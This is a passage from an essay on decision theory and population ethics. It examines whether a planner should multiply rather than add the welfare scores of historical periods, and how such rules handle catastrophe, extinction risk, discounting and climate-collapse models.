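Under the geometric mean, however, a long ordinary future can dilute a disaster. One period at 0.01 among 1,000 at 1 leaves a mean of about 0.995, which is higher than that of a short, steady history at 0.99. An extra period also now makes a history worse whenever it scores below the history's own average. After ten periods at 2, every further period at 1.9 lowers the mean, so the history would rank higher if humanity died out after the tenth. A planner who adopted the geometric mean to stop penalising long histories would therefore still penalise some of them, even when civilisation is flourishing.

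### Histories that already contain a zero

If one period scores 0, the product is 0 whether the next nine periods each score 2 or 0.01. A planner who multiplies scores therefore has no reason to rebuild after a catastrophe or to prevent another one. The third axiom of *Back to Bentham?* requires that replacing part of a history with something better always makes the whole better. The product rule violates this axiom whenever another part scores 0.

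A zero in the past has the same effect. If the century of the Black Death scored zero, all choices since then tie.

Leaving the past out of the calculation solves this without otherwise changing how plans compare, since positive past scores cancel anyway. But it doesn't help with a future disaster that no choice can prevent. Until the disaster is over, every plan has a product of zero, so the planner has no reason to store food or seeds for the survivors. The planner starts to prefer a quick recovery only once the disaster has passed and dropped out of the calculation, when it may be too late to prepare for one.

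Researchers who study how to divide goods fairly have a better solution to this problem, which they face when every possible division leaves someone with nothing. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020) describes a case in which two of three people want only the same single item. One of them must go without, so the product of the three people's utilities is always zero. The paper takes its remedy from Caragiannis and colleagues. *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) defines the rule as first selecting the divisions that give as many people as possible a positive utility, then choosing the one among these with the largest product of the positive utilities.

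For histories of equal length, the planner would first minimise the number of periods at zero and then maximise the product of the other scores. Under this rule, recovery ranks above continued misery. A past or unavoidable zero counts equally against every option, and no later gain can offset a zero that the planner could have avoided. This is the best repair available for anyone who mainly wants to prevent such offsetting.

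Weymark and Tsui's impossibility result does not apply to the two-step rule because the rule is not continuous. A history with scores of one billionth and 1 outranks one with scores of 0 and 2, but the order reverses if the billionth becomes zero. The rule also needs an amendment for histories of different lengths. If the first step is to maximise the number of positive periods, eleven periods at 0.01 outrank ten at 2. If it is to minimise the number of zeros, length has no effect at the first step, and the number 1 again has a special role at the second.

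### Floors

A simpler repair is to set a floor, the lowest score any period can receive. With a floor of one millionth, a history that includes a disaster no longer has a product of zero, so better continuations rank above worse ones. But the floor also lets later gains offset the disaster. With a baseline of 1, twenty later periods at 2 are enough, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

Statisticians often add a constant to every value instead. De la Cruz and Kreft (2018), in *Geometric mean extension for data sets with zeros*, list studies in epidemiology, marine ecology and other fields that add 1 to every value, take the geometric mean and subtract 1 again. They object that adding 1 is arbitrary. For period scores, the choice of constant can decide the ranking. In the earlier example, adding 1 before multiplying put one zero followed by nine 2s ahead of ten periods at 1. If a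 smaller unit makes all the scores a thousand times as large, adding 1 puts the steady history ahead, by about 1.0 × 10³⁰ to 0.5 × 10³⁰. Adding a constant therefore gives up the product rule's main practical advantage, which is that the unit doesn't affect the ranking.

Economists face the same problem with earnings data, where they often use log(1 + Y) because some people earn nothing. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove that if a policy changes the share of people at zero, its average effect on this measure can be any size, depending on the unit of earnings. They reanalysed recent papers in the *American Economic Review* that used a similar formula. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100, as when converting dollars to cents, changed the estimated effect by more than 100 percent.

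De la Cruz and Kreft propose adding a small constant to each value, calculated from the data so that it barely changes the geometric mean of the positive values. When they compare several data sets, they use the smallest of the sets' constants. If a planner did the same, considering a third history could lower the constant and reverse the ranking of the first two. For example, a history with scores of 0 and 100 beats one with scores of 1 and 1 when the constant is 0.02, but loses when it is 0.01.

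A floor that scales with the unit avoids this. *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022) considers constants proportional to the average value that a statistical model predicts, which scale with the data. The counterpart for histories is a floor at a fixed fraction of the baseline score. The fraction is still a moral choice. Chen and Roth advise economists who value gains to the poor more highly to state directly how much a move away from zero is worth, and that advice applies here too. With a floor at a millionth of the baseline, twenty doublings offset one ruined century. Someone who finds that figure too low can choose a smaller fraction. As the fraction shrinks towards zero, the ranking of any two histories of equal length approaches their ranking under the two-step rule.

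### Errors near zero

Under the sum rule, an error of 0.01 in one period's score changes the total by 0.01, whichever period it affects. Under the product rule, the same error changes the product by 1 percent if the true score is 1 and by half if the true score is 0.02. The planner therefore has to measure the worst period most precisely, and that period is also likely to have the poorest records.

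Suppose a planner estimates that a disaster would score 0.01, but the true score could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02. If the baseline is 1 and each later good period scores 2, offsetting the disaster takes six good periods at a score of 0.02 and seven at 0.01. At 0, no number of good periods is enough. Under the sum rule, one good period is enough in every case. Rounding causes the same problem. If planners score periods in whole numbers from 0 to 100, a century that scores 0.4 is rounded to 0, which nothing can offset, while one that scores 0.6 is rounded to 1.

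A planner can limit the damage by setting the floor at the lowest score that anyone can reliably distinguish from zero. If that is 0.01, seven later periods at 2 offset even the worst catastrophe. Without a floor, exaggerated forecasts of prosperity after a disaster can't sway the planner, but only if everyone agrees that the disaster scores exactly zero. An adviser who wants a ruinous project approved can argue, without exaggerating those forecasts, that the ruined century would score 0.01 instead of zero.

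## Choosing between risky futures with multiplied scores

An action usually leads to one of several possible histories, and the planner knows at best how probable each one is. Multiplying the scores gives each history a value, but the planner still has to combine those values to evaluate the action.

### The expected product

The obvious way to compare risky futures is by their *expected product*, which is the average of the possible products weighted by probability. Suppose a safe path scores 0.9 in each of ten periods. A risky path scores 0.9 in the first period, or 0 if a disaster occurs, which has probability p. It scores 1 in each of the other nine periods either way.

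Safe path: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

Risky path: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 0.9 = 0.9 × (1 − p)

The risky path has the higher expected product whenever p is below about 0.61. A planner who uses this method would therefore accept an even chance of a ruined century in return for raising the other nine centuries from 0.9 to 1. The disaster makes the product zero only in the history where it happens, and the expected product also includes the history where it doesn't. The claim that no later gain can offset a zero therefore holds only when the disaster is certain.

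Adding the scores protects the first century even less in this example. The risky path totals 9 if the disaster happens, the same as the safe path, so the risky path has the higher expected sum at any probability of disaster below 1. But if the disaster is extinction, all ten periods score 0, and the expected sum of the risky path falls to 9.9 × (1 − p). This exceeds 9 only if p is below one in eleven, or about 9 percent, so a planner who adds would refuse a 10 percent risk of extinction. The expected product does not change, because the product was already 0 if the disaster happened, so a planner who multiplies would still accept a 60 percent risk.

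The gap widens as the future gets longer. With 100 periods instead of ten, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is still just under 10 percent under the expected sum, but it is 99.997 percent under the expected product. Raising 99 periods from 0.9 to 1 multiplies the product by about 34,000, so any chance above about 1 in 34,000 of getting that history gives a higher expected product than the safe path.

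A planner can avoid this by averaging a different number. The geometric mean ranks histories of ten periods in the same order as the product, but using it lowers the highest acceptable risk from 61 percent to 9 percent, because the risky path has an expected geometric mean of about 0.99 × (1 − p), against 0.9 for the safe path. Averaging the logarithm of the product also leaves the ranking of known histories unchanged, but it makes no risk acceptable. A catastrophe's score of zero has a logarithm of minus infinity, and any chance of that makes the average minus infinity. If the planner raises the product to a power a before averaging, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 0.9^(9a), which can be anything between 0 and 1. The product rule for known histories is compatible with almost any attitude to risk, so the planner needs a separate argument to choose one.

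### Keeney's multiplicative form

Decision analysts start with the gambles a person would accept and work out what formula those choices imply. Keeney set out the conditions for adding or multiplying scores in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974), and they became a standard tool through the book he wrote with Howard Raiffa, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives*. The theory covers any decision with several attributes, such as the cost and safety of an airport. When it is applied to histories, each time period is an attribute.

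The first condition, *preferential independence*, means that the trade-offs a planner would make between two periods don't depend on the scores of the other periods. The second, *utility independence*, means that the planner's preferences among gambles over one period's score don't depend on the fixed scores of the other periods. Keeney (1975) explains in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* that a planner with three or more periods needs to check utility independence for only one of them, and preferential independence for each pair that includes it. With two periods, each must be utility independent of the other.

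If the conditions hold, the utility u of a history is either a weighted sum of the utilities of its periods or takes this form:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kw₁u₁) × (1 + Kw₂u₂) × … × (1 + Kw_Tu_T)

All utilities run from 0 to 1. Each period's weight w is also between 0 and 1, and equals the utility of a history in which that period is as good as possible and every other period is as bad as possible. The weights determine the interaction constant K, because a history that is as good as possible in every period must have a utility of 1. If the weights add up to 1, K is 0 and a history's utility is the weighted sum of its periods' utilities. If they add up to less than 1, K is positive, and if they add up to more than 1, K is between −1 and 0.

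With two periods, multiplying out the brackets gives

u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + Kw₁w₂u₁u₂.

If both weights are 0.1, K is 80 and the formula becomes 0.1u₁ + 0.1u₂ + 0.8u₁u₂. The periods are complements, so an improvement in one is worth more when the other is going well. If both weights are 0.7, K is about −0.82 and the formula becomes 0.7u₁ + 0.7u₂ − 0.4u₁u₂. The periods are now substitutes, so an improvement in one is worth less when the other is going well.

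As the weights shrink towards zero, the formula approaches u₁u₂, and a history with one perfect period and one that scores zero becomes worth nothing. With weights of 0.1, that history is worth 0.1, the same as a history that scores 0.25 in both periods. A perfect later period therefore offsets a zero whenever the baseline is 0.25 or lower in both periods.

The weights also let the planner test whether the pure product is the right formula. Keeney used questions about trade-offs and gambles to work out the preferences of a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance running short against letting blood expire. An analyst could similarly ask a planner to compare two options. In the first, the first century is ruined and the second is perfect. The other is a gamble in which both centuries are perfect with probability q and both are ruined otherwise.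 The value of q at which the planner is indifferent is the weight of the second century. Only a planner who answers zero, and so sees no value in a perfect century after a ruined one, has the preferences that the pure product describes.

Strictly speaking, the pure product also fails Keeney's conditions. It violates utility independence because all gambles over one century tie when the other century scores zero, but not when it scores above zero. Excluding zeros would restore the condition, but it would also remove the only scores to which the argument for multiplying applies.

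The multiplicative form needs limits on how good or bad a period can be. In the two-period formula, raising u₁ by one unit raises the utility of the history by w₁ × (1 + Kw₂u₂). If K is positive, this amount is negative when u₂ is low enough, so improving the first period makes the history worse. If K is negative, the same happens when u₂ is high enough. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) shows that when utility has no upper or lower limit, either such reversals occur or the formula must be additive. To avoid reversals, a planner who thinks there is no limit to how terrible or wonderful a century could be has to add the scores instead of multiplying them.

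### Two opposite kinds of multiplication

The sign of K determines how a planner feels about combining good and bad periods in one future, an attitude Scott Richard described in the 1970s. Two gambles illustrate it. In the first, a fair coin decides whether both periods score 1 or both score 0.2. In the second, the coin decides which period scores 1 and which scores 0.2. In both gambles, each period has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0.2, so the gambles differ only in whether the two periods get the same score.

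| What the planner averages | First gamble | Second gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, s₁ × s₂ | 0.52 | 0.20 | First |
| Sum, s₁ + s₂ | 1.2 | 1.2 | Neither |
| Negative exponential, −e^−(s₁+s₂) | −0.403 | −0.301 | Second |

Preferring the second gamble is called *correlation aversion*. In Keeney's two-period formula, the first gamble's advantage is half of Kw₁w₂ times the square of the utility difference between a good period and a bad one, so it has the same sign as K.

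The last row of the table also involves multiplication, because e^−(s₁+s₂) equals e^−s₁ × e^−s₂. The minus sign in front reverses the attitude to correlation. Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, compares three forms of utility function and finds that only the "negative multiplicative form" has this kind of risk aversion. *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions* extends his results on multivariate risk to much more general utility functions.

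The phrase "multiplicative utility" can therefore refer to either of two opposite attitudes. In *Multiplicative Utilities for Health and Consumption*, Lichtendahl and Bodily (2012) recommend two multiplicative formulas for decisions about lifetime health and spending, partly because, unlike additive formulas, these can express correlation aversion in spending. *Multiattribute Utility Satisfying a Preference for Combining Good with Bad* shows that anyone who wants more of every attribute and would rather combine good gambles with bad ones than good with good and bad with bad should use a weighted average of exponential utilities. Neither paper supports multiplying the scores themselves, which produces the opposite preference.

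How a planner ranks known histories and how the planner feels about correlation are separate choices. A planner who is averse to correlation may still sacrifice a century for later gains. The negative exponential in the table ranks known histories exactly as the sum rule does, so later gains can offset a zero. A planner can also keep the product rule's ranking of known histories and still be averse to correlation, for example by averaging −1/(s₁s₂). This gives the first gamble a value of −13 and the second a value of −5, so the planner prefers the second.

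The expected product favours correlation between bad periods because another bad period lowers the product less when the history already contains one. If bad periods score 0, a planner maximising the expected product would accept a 99 percent risk of immediate extinction to avoid one ruined century followed by a full recovery. With the temporary catastrophe, one century scores 0 and nine score 1, so the product is 0. The gamble has a 1 percent chance that all ten centuries score 1, so its expected product is 0.01. The expected sums are 9 for the temporary catastrophe and 0.1 for the gamble, so adding the scores would reverse the choice.

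Someone who cares about equality between generations has a reason to prefer the first of Richard's gambles, because neither period ever does better than the other. But this is a weak reason to risk extinction, since equality between ten centuries has little value if it results from everyone being dead.

### The geometric expectation

If averaging lets risk back in, the planner can multiply across possible histories too. The *geometric expectation* raises the value of each possible outcome to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

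G = v₁^p₁ × v₂^p₂ × … × v_n^p_n

An even chance of 1 and 0.04 has an arithmetic average of 0.52 but a geometric expectation of 0.2. The geometric expectation is never higher than the arithmetic average, and the two are equal only when the value is certain. When the values are products of period scores, correlation between periods no longer affects the geometric expectation, and both of Richard's gambles have a value of 0.2.

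Any chance of an outcome worth zero makes the geometric expectation zero. For the safe and risky paths described earlier, the table gives the highest probability of disaster that is acceptable under each combination of methods.

| Within each history | Across possible histories | Temporary catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Arithmetic average | Any | 9% |
| Multiply | Arithmetic average | 61% | 61% |
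| Add | Geometric expectation | Any | None |
| Multiply | Geometric expectation | None | None |

Only a planner who multiplies at both stages refuses every risk of a ruined century. The planner in the third row doesn't multiply scores over time. This planner rejects any risk of losing everything but treats a temporary catastrophe as a loss that later gains can offset, which may appeal more to someone whose main concern is extinction.

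### Continuity and the price of absolute caution

The standard case for the arithmetic average is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One of these axioms, *continuity*, requires that, given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, some gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain.

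The geometric expectation violates this axiom if the bad outcome is worth zero. A gamble that could end in that outcome has a value of zero, however unlikely the outcome is and however good the best one is, so it ranks below any middling outcome with a positive value. A gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of a zero also ranks equal to one with a 50% chance. Since every real plan carries some risk of disaster, they would all have a value of zero.

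Harwood, in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, suggests a way to break these ties. The planner replaces each zero with a small positive number ε, divides the geometric expectation of one gamble by that of the other, and takes the limit as ε goes to zero. If the first gamble has probability p of disaster and the second has probability q, the ratio contains the factor ε^(p−q). The ratio goes to zero if p is larger and to infinity if q is larger, so the planner always chooses the gamble with the lower risk of disaster. The other outcomes matter only if the risks are equal. This is the counterpart, for risks, of the rule that first minimises the number of periods at zero.

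The repair restores the ranking but creates serious problems. Harwood imagines a choice between losing 99.9 percent of the population for certain and accepting an extinction risk of 10^−100000, with an arbitrarily large population if extinction doesn't happen. The repaired rule ranks the certain loss higher. In ordinary planning, even the smallest difference in estimated risk would settle the choice. If two energy policies had catastrophe risks of 1.000001 and 1.000002 percent, their effects on health, income and everything else would not count, even though nobody can estimate such risks to six decimal places.

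In *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility*, an essay on the same idea, Harwood concedes that violating continuity lets someone lead a planner into choices that almost certainly leave the planner worse off. Violations of the other axioms can make the loss certain. A commenter replies that near-certain exploitation is not exploitation, and that a person who rejects continuity has no reason to accept an argument that assumes a weaker version of it. This reply seems logically right, but ignoring everything except the last decimal place of a risk still leads to bad decisions, whether or not anyone exploits it.

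### Harwood's case for the geometric expectation

Harwood's most persuasive example is a gamble with a 51 percent chance of doubling all the goodness in the universe and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. The economist Tyler Cowen put a version of this gamble to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he would accept it. The expected value is 1.02 times the current value, so anyone who maximises expected value must accept every time the gamble is offered. After ten rounds, the chance that anything is left is about 0.12 percent. The geometric expectation of a single round is zero, so a planner who uses it would refuse the first offer.

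The example is a powerful objection to maximising expected value, but it does not show that the geometric expectation is the right alternative. A planner who averages the square root of value would also refuse the gamble, because it scores 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for refusing. Yet this planner would still accept a one-in-a-billion risk for a substantial gain.

Someone who multiplies scores over time would draw the opposite conclusion from the example, unless they used the geometric expectation instead of the arithmetic average. Doubling the scores of ten periods multiplies their product by 1,024, so a planner who maximises the expected product would accept the gamble even with a 0.1 percent chance of survival.

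The second part of Harwood's case concerns tiny chances of enormous gains, a problem philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*. Suppose a gamble has a 99 percent chance of halving the current value and a 1 percent chance of a gain. Someone who maximises expected value accepts if the gain is more than 49.5 times the current value. Under the geometric expectation, the gain has to be about 6 × 10²⁹ times the current value, and no gain is large enough if losing would reduce the value to zero. Harwood thinks extreme caution about ruin is no more absurd than extreme willingness to chase small chances of a huge gain, and he finds neither method better on this point.

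Some objections concern the people who bear the risk. Carlsmith considers a choice between saving one of a thousand people for certain and taking a 1 percent chance of saving them all. The gamble gives each person a 1 percent chance of survival instead of 0.1 percent, so all thousand would vote for it if they didn't know whom the certain option would save. The geometric expectation of the number saved is 1 for the certain option and 0 for the gamble, so the planner chooses the certain option despite the unanimous vote.

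The planner's choice also depends on people it doesn't affect. If the planner counts everyone alive and a million other people are safe, the geometric expectation is about 1,000,010 for the gamble and 1,000,001 for the alternative, so the planner now prefers the gamble. Geometric and arithmetic expectations nearly agree when the stakes are a small part of the total, so counting unaffected people makes a planner who uses the geometric expectation less cautious.

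Harwood illustrates the same problem with a starship captain whose fleet carries a million people, half of them in danger. He can save 40,000 of those in danger for certain or take a 10 percent chance of saving all 500,000. A second fleet, which also set out with a million people, is light years away and out of contact. If it has perished, the geometric expectation of the number of surviving humans is 540,000 for the certain rescue and about 536,000 for the gamble. If it is intact, the figures are 1,540,000 and about 1,544,000. The captain's best choice therefore depends on whether the second fleet has survived, even though he can't affect it.

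This seems absurd at first, but Harwood defends it with the example of a conservationist protecting a colony of rare parrots. She might reasonably take more risks after learning that another large colony exists. The defence works when the goal is a species' survival, since losing the last parrots is different from losing some of them. It works less well for the captain, who is trying to save half a million individual lives, because each of those people has as much to lose whether or not the other fleet survived.

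Whether the past affects a planner's choice between risky futures depends on how the planner combines the period scores within each history. If the planner multiplies them, positive past scores cancel out, but if the planner adds them, a very good past raises every total and makes the planner more willing to take risks with the future. A planner who refuses to gamble with extinction when counting only the next ten centuries might accept the same gamble after adding the value of the previous hundred centuries.

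### What "utility" means

Another objection is that maximising the geometric expectation of utility makes no sense, because von Neumann and Morgenstern define utility as the number whose expected value a consistent person maximises. The logarithm of the geometric expectation is the expected value of the logarithm, so on this view, someone who seems to maximise the geometric expectation of a quantity has a utility function that is the logarithm of that quantity.

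Harwood replies that he uses "utility" to mean how good an outcome is. Two people can agree about how good every outcome is and still disagree about which gambles to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes both starting points. One can treat utility and probability as basic and use them to determine what a person should prefer, or treat preferences as basic and derive utilities and probabilities from them.

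A commenter on Harwood's essay answers with the example of a robot that makes decisions on someone's behalf. The owner would want to know how the robot combines scores under uncertainty before scoring each outcome, because the scores that produce the right behaviour depend on the method. The commenter concludes that it is simpler to use the arithmetic average and put everything else into the scores. Harwood replies that this can't reproduce every kind of behaviour, because an arithmetic average of finite utilities never makes avoiding a particular outcome an absolute priority.

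Period scores are utilities in Harwood's sense, so the planner can't assume that the arithmetic average is the right way to handle risk just because a theorem about a different kind of utility uses it. But if no value is zero, the robot's owner can take logarithms and average those without losing anything. The two descriptions differ in practice only at zero, where choosing between them means deciding whether to accept continuity.

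### Garrabrant's couple

Garrabrant rejects a different axiom, *independence*. It requires that if one option is better than another, it remains better when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. His example is a couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is also an 80 percent chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like even more. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his story:

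| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The couple multiplies Alice's expected utility by Bob's. If California is not a possibility, Boston has the higher product, 0.16 to Atlanta's 0.1. If they will move to California should the offer come, they still have to choose a city in case it doesn't. Planning on Atlanta gives Alice an expected utility of 0.52 and Bob 0.82, for a product of about 0.43. Planning on Boston gives them 0.4 and 0.88, for a product of about 0.35. They choose Atlanta, because Bob already gets what he wants in most of the possible futures.

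The usual worry about violating independence is that someone could exploit the couple. If the offer falls through, they might seem willing to pay to switch from Atlanta to Boston, the city they would have chosen if California had never come up. Garrabrant answers that they would stick to the plan, since they still care about having been fair across all the possibilities. Critics respond that this describes a procedure for settling disputes between two people rather than a preference a single rational person could have. They add that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant assumes compensation on that scale isn't possible.

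If periods take the place of people, the planner calculates each period's expected score and multiplies the results. The planner would then accept the risky path with up to a 61 percent chance of a temporary catastrophe, but only up to about a 9 percent chance of extinction, because extinction lowers every period's expected score, not just the first period's. This method is better than the expected product in that it treats the two kinds of catastrophe differently.

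A weakness of multiplying expected scores is that a planner can avoid a value of 0 by tossing a coin. Suppose one of two centuries must score 0 while the other scores 1. Choosing which one to ruin gives a value of 0, but if a coin decides, each century has an expected score of 0.5 and the plan has a value of 0.25. A coin toss can be a fair way to choose between two people with equal claims, and perhaps also between two generations. But the method ranks the coin toss above a deliberate choice only because it gives each century a chance of escaping ruin, even though one of them is still certain to be ruined.

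### Growth that compounds

Part of the appeal of geometric averaging comes from gambling and investment. Suppose a coin toss raises a person's wealth by 50 percent on heads and lowers it by 40 percent on tails. The average result is a gain of 5 percent. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so someone who keeps playing with everything they own will almost certainly lose nearly all of it. The geometric expectation is the typical growth factor per toss, which is √0.9, or about 0.949.

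Harwood applies the same numbers to a population of a million that grows by half or shrinks by 40 percent in each generation. After 100 generations, the expected population is about 132 million, but a typical population is about 5,000. After 300 generations, the expected population exceeds two trillion, while a typical population has fallen below one person. A few extremely large populations account for almost all of the average.

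In 1956 John Kelly showed how to size bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run, which amounts to maximising its geometric expectation. If a bet on a fair coin pays ten times the stake on heads and loses the stake on tails, a Kelly bettor stakes 45 percent of their wealth each time. Someone who maximises expected wealth stakes everything each time and soon goes bankrupt. With enough bets, the Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up ahead of anyone who uses an essentially different strategy.

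Paul Samuelson called it a fallacy to conclude that everyone should therefore bet this way. A strategy can be almost certain to finish ahead and still not be the best for a particular investor, because the size of the gains or losses in the remaining cases also matters. An investor who strongly dislikes losses might sensibly stake less than Kelly recommends, and one who cares mostly about very large winnings might stake more.

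The physicist Ole Peters revived the debate in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019). A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over time equals its average across all possible outcomes at one moment. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, and Peters argues that economists are wrong to use the average across outcomes for a person who lives through only one sequence of tosses. Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang criticised this approach the following year. Harwood asks whether the approach is a good guide to what people should do, and leaves aside whether it describes how they behave.

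His best argument is that humanity cannot pool its risks. If many people play the coin game independently and the winners give half of their gains to the losers, each winner gains 25 percent and each loser loses 15 percent. The average gain is still 5 percent, but the typical growth factor rises from 0.949 to about 1.03, so the game becomes worth repeating. Our Earth has no other Earths to share gains and losses with. This is a good reason to be cautious about gambles with the whole future, but a planner who adds period scores can also act on it. In the planner's forecasts, the population would die out in most of the possible histories. If there is a limit to how much population growth can raise a period's score, a few enormous populations can't make up for the centuries with no people.

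A growth factor is not a period score, so compounding belongs in the forecast of each score. Multiplying the scores as well counts the same loss repeatedly. Suppose each period's score is proportional to its population, and a disaster in the first of ten generations leaves every generation 40 percent smaller than it would have been. The sum of the scores falls by 40 percent, as does the total number of people who ever live. The product falls by 99.4 percent, because all ten scores are multiplied by 0.6.

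## Economic models of climate collapse and extinction

Economists usually discount the welfare of future generations by between 1 and 5 percent a year. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that when people live can't affect how much their happiness matters. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal replied in the 1970s that later people count for less only because they may never exist. A planner who adds up expected welfare will discount the future if the world has some chance of ending each year. This justifies a discount rate only if the yearly chance of extinction is as large as the rate. At 5 percent a year, humanity would probably be gone within 14 years, and at 1 percent within 69.

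*Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* (Bommier and Zuber, 2008) shows how a planner can discount heavily while treating all generations alike and believing that extinction is very unlikely. This planner multiplies scores across generations, and a planner of the same kind makes drastic emissions cuts in a later paper's climate model. In both papers, later gains can still offset a temporary catastrophe, so they support the product rule less than they seem to.

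### Three axioms and a formula

In Bommier and Zuber's model, each generation lives for one period, and the world ends after a finite but unknown number of generations. A generation that never exists has a utility of 0. The planner maximises expected utility and accepts three axioms. *Restricted Pareto* applies when the generations face independent risks. If one plan is at least as good as another for every generation, the planner must rank it at least as high, and must rank it strictly higher if it is better for some generation. Under *independence of the utilities of the dead*, the choice between two plans with the same past doesn't depend on how good that past was. Under *anonymity*, swapping the utilities of two generations in a history without risk leaves the history's value unchanged.

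Bommier and Zuber prove that the value of a history must then be either the sum of the generations' utilities or

U = [1 − (1 − εu₁) × (1 − εu₂) × (1 − εu₃) × …] ÷ ε,

where ε is a constant other than zero and εu is always below 1. As ε approaches zero, the formula approaches the sum. If the planner had to respect unanimous preferences about correlated risks as well, only the sum would remain. Multiplication enters because the planner may care how the risks of different generations combine.

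Bommier and Zuber take their definition of *catastrophe avoidance* from Keeney's work on risks to life. When two risks have the same expected number of deaths, a planner with this preference chooses the one with fewer possible deaths and a higher probability, such as a 10 percent chance of ten deaths over a 1 percent chance of a hundred. The axioms don't require catastrophe avoidance. A positive ε produces it, and a negative ε produces the opposite preference, *risk equity*, so the formula can represent either of the attitudes to correlation described earlier.

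Catastrophe avoidance can override what every generation wants. Suppose that under one plan, a coin toss decides whether two generations both get a utility of 1 or both get 0. Under another, the toss decides which generation gets 0.8 and which gets 0. Each generation's expected utility is 0.5 under the first plan and 0.4 under the second. With ε = 0.5, however, the planner's expected value is 0.75 for the first plan and 0.8 for the second. The planner therefore chooses the second plan, although each generation expects less from it, because it rules out both generations getting 0.

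### Offsetting when the history is certain

With two generations and ε = 0.25, if both have a utility of 1, each contributes a factor of 0.75, and the history has a value of 1.75. If one has a utility of 0 and the other has 2, the factors are 1 and 0.5, and the value is 2. One good generation therefore more than offsets a generation at zero. Under the sum rule, the two histories tie.

For a positive ε, ranking histories by this formula is the same as ranking them by the sum of −log(1 − εu) over the generations. This rescaled score is finite at zero, so enough good generations can always offset a ruined one. The score rises faster as utility grows, which gives extra weight to gains in generations that are already doing well. The formula therefore protects the worst-off generation slightly less than plain addition does.

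A negative ε gives low utilities extra weight. Each factor is then 1 plus a weighted utility, as in Keeney's form, so later gains can still offset a generation at zero. The version most like the product rule thus favours risk equity over catastrophe avoidance. A factor of zero would make the other generations' gains worthless and violate Restricted Pareto, but no version contains one.

### How a tiny risk produces a large discount

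Suppose that each year has a utility of 1 for as long as the world lasts, that the chance of extinction is one in 100,000 a year, and that ε is 0.015. The value of a history stays below 1/ε, or about 66.7, however long it lasts. A small improvement to one year raises that value by the size of the improvement multiplied by a factor of 0.985 for each other year. The same improvement therefore adds less to a long history than to a short one.

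Within any single history, improving one year is worth as much as improving any other. But the first year occurs in every possible history, including the short ones, where an improvement counts most, while the hundred-and-first occurs only in histories longer than a century, where an improvement counts for much less. Averaged over the possible histories, each year's weight is the previous year's multiplied by (1 − 0.00001) × (1 − 0.015). This is a discount of about 1.5 percent a year, of which the extinction risk itself accounts for only 0.001 percentage points. A small gain in a hundred years counts for 22 percent as much as the same gain now. A planner who added utilities and faced the same risk would count it at 99.9 percent.

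The argument separates the discount rate from the probability of extinction, but its equal treatment of generations is fragile. If the planner knew that the world would last exactly 100,000 years, every year would have the same weight and the discount would vanish. If the planner instead faced a small yearly risk of extinction, with about the same expected lifespan, the full 1.5 percent discount would return.

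Disturbingly, the ceiling on value also means that the planner would choose certain extinction after a hundred good years over a plan with a 25 percent risk of immediate extinction and a million good years otherwise. A hundred good years are worth about 52, while a million are worth about 66.7, so the second plan has an expected value of only 50. A planner who added utilities would compare 100 with 750,000 and choose the second plan. Catastrophe avoidance makes a planner very cautious about extinction in the near future but almost indifferent to whether it happens after a thousand years or a million.

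### A climate model with a risk of collapse

*Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2014) compares an additive and a multiplicative planner in a model of economic growth where capital is used to produce goods and production emits greenhouse gases. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, investment and cleaner production. Emissions add to a slowly decaying stock of atmospheric carbon, and a larger stock raises the yearly probability of a collapse. The collapse is irreversible, and living standards after it do not depend on anything done before it. To isolate the effect of this risk, the model leaves out all other climate damage.

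If c is consumption and collapse comes at time t, the two planners value the history as follows.

Additive: U = ∫ e^(−θτ) u(c) dτ

Multiplicative: U = [1 − exp(−ε ∫ u(c) dτ)] ÷ ε

Both integrals run from now until t. The constant θ is the rate of *pure time preference*, the rate at which the additive planner discounts later welfare merely because it is later. A utility of 0 stands for the standard of living after a collapse.

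The second formula is the continuous counterpart of Bommier and Zuber's product, because each short interval multiplies the exponential by a factor. Like the negative exponential described earlier, it ranks histories that are certain in the same order as the sum rule, whatever the value of ε. The multiplicative planner's caution comes entirely from aversion to risk over whole histories, and the formula allows later gains to offset a loss.

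With the paper's utility function, later gains can easily offset a temporary disaster. Consumption starts at about $6,500 per person a year, and a collapse lowers it to about $1,000. If consumption recovers after one year, the multiplicative planner needs ten later years at $20,000 instead of $6,500 to make up for the loss, even if they come a century afterwards. The additive planner, who discounts at 1.5 percent a year, would need about 70 such years if they began a century later. So when the future is certain, the multiplicative planner is more willing to sacrifice the present. For both planners, the only fall in consumption that later gains cannot offset is a fall to zero, where utility is minus infinity.

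### Two planners with the same interest rate

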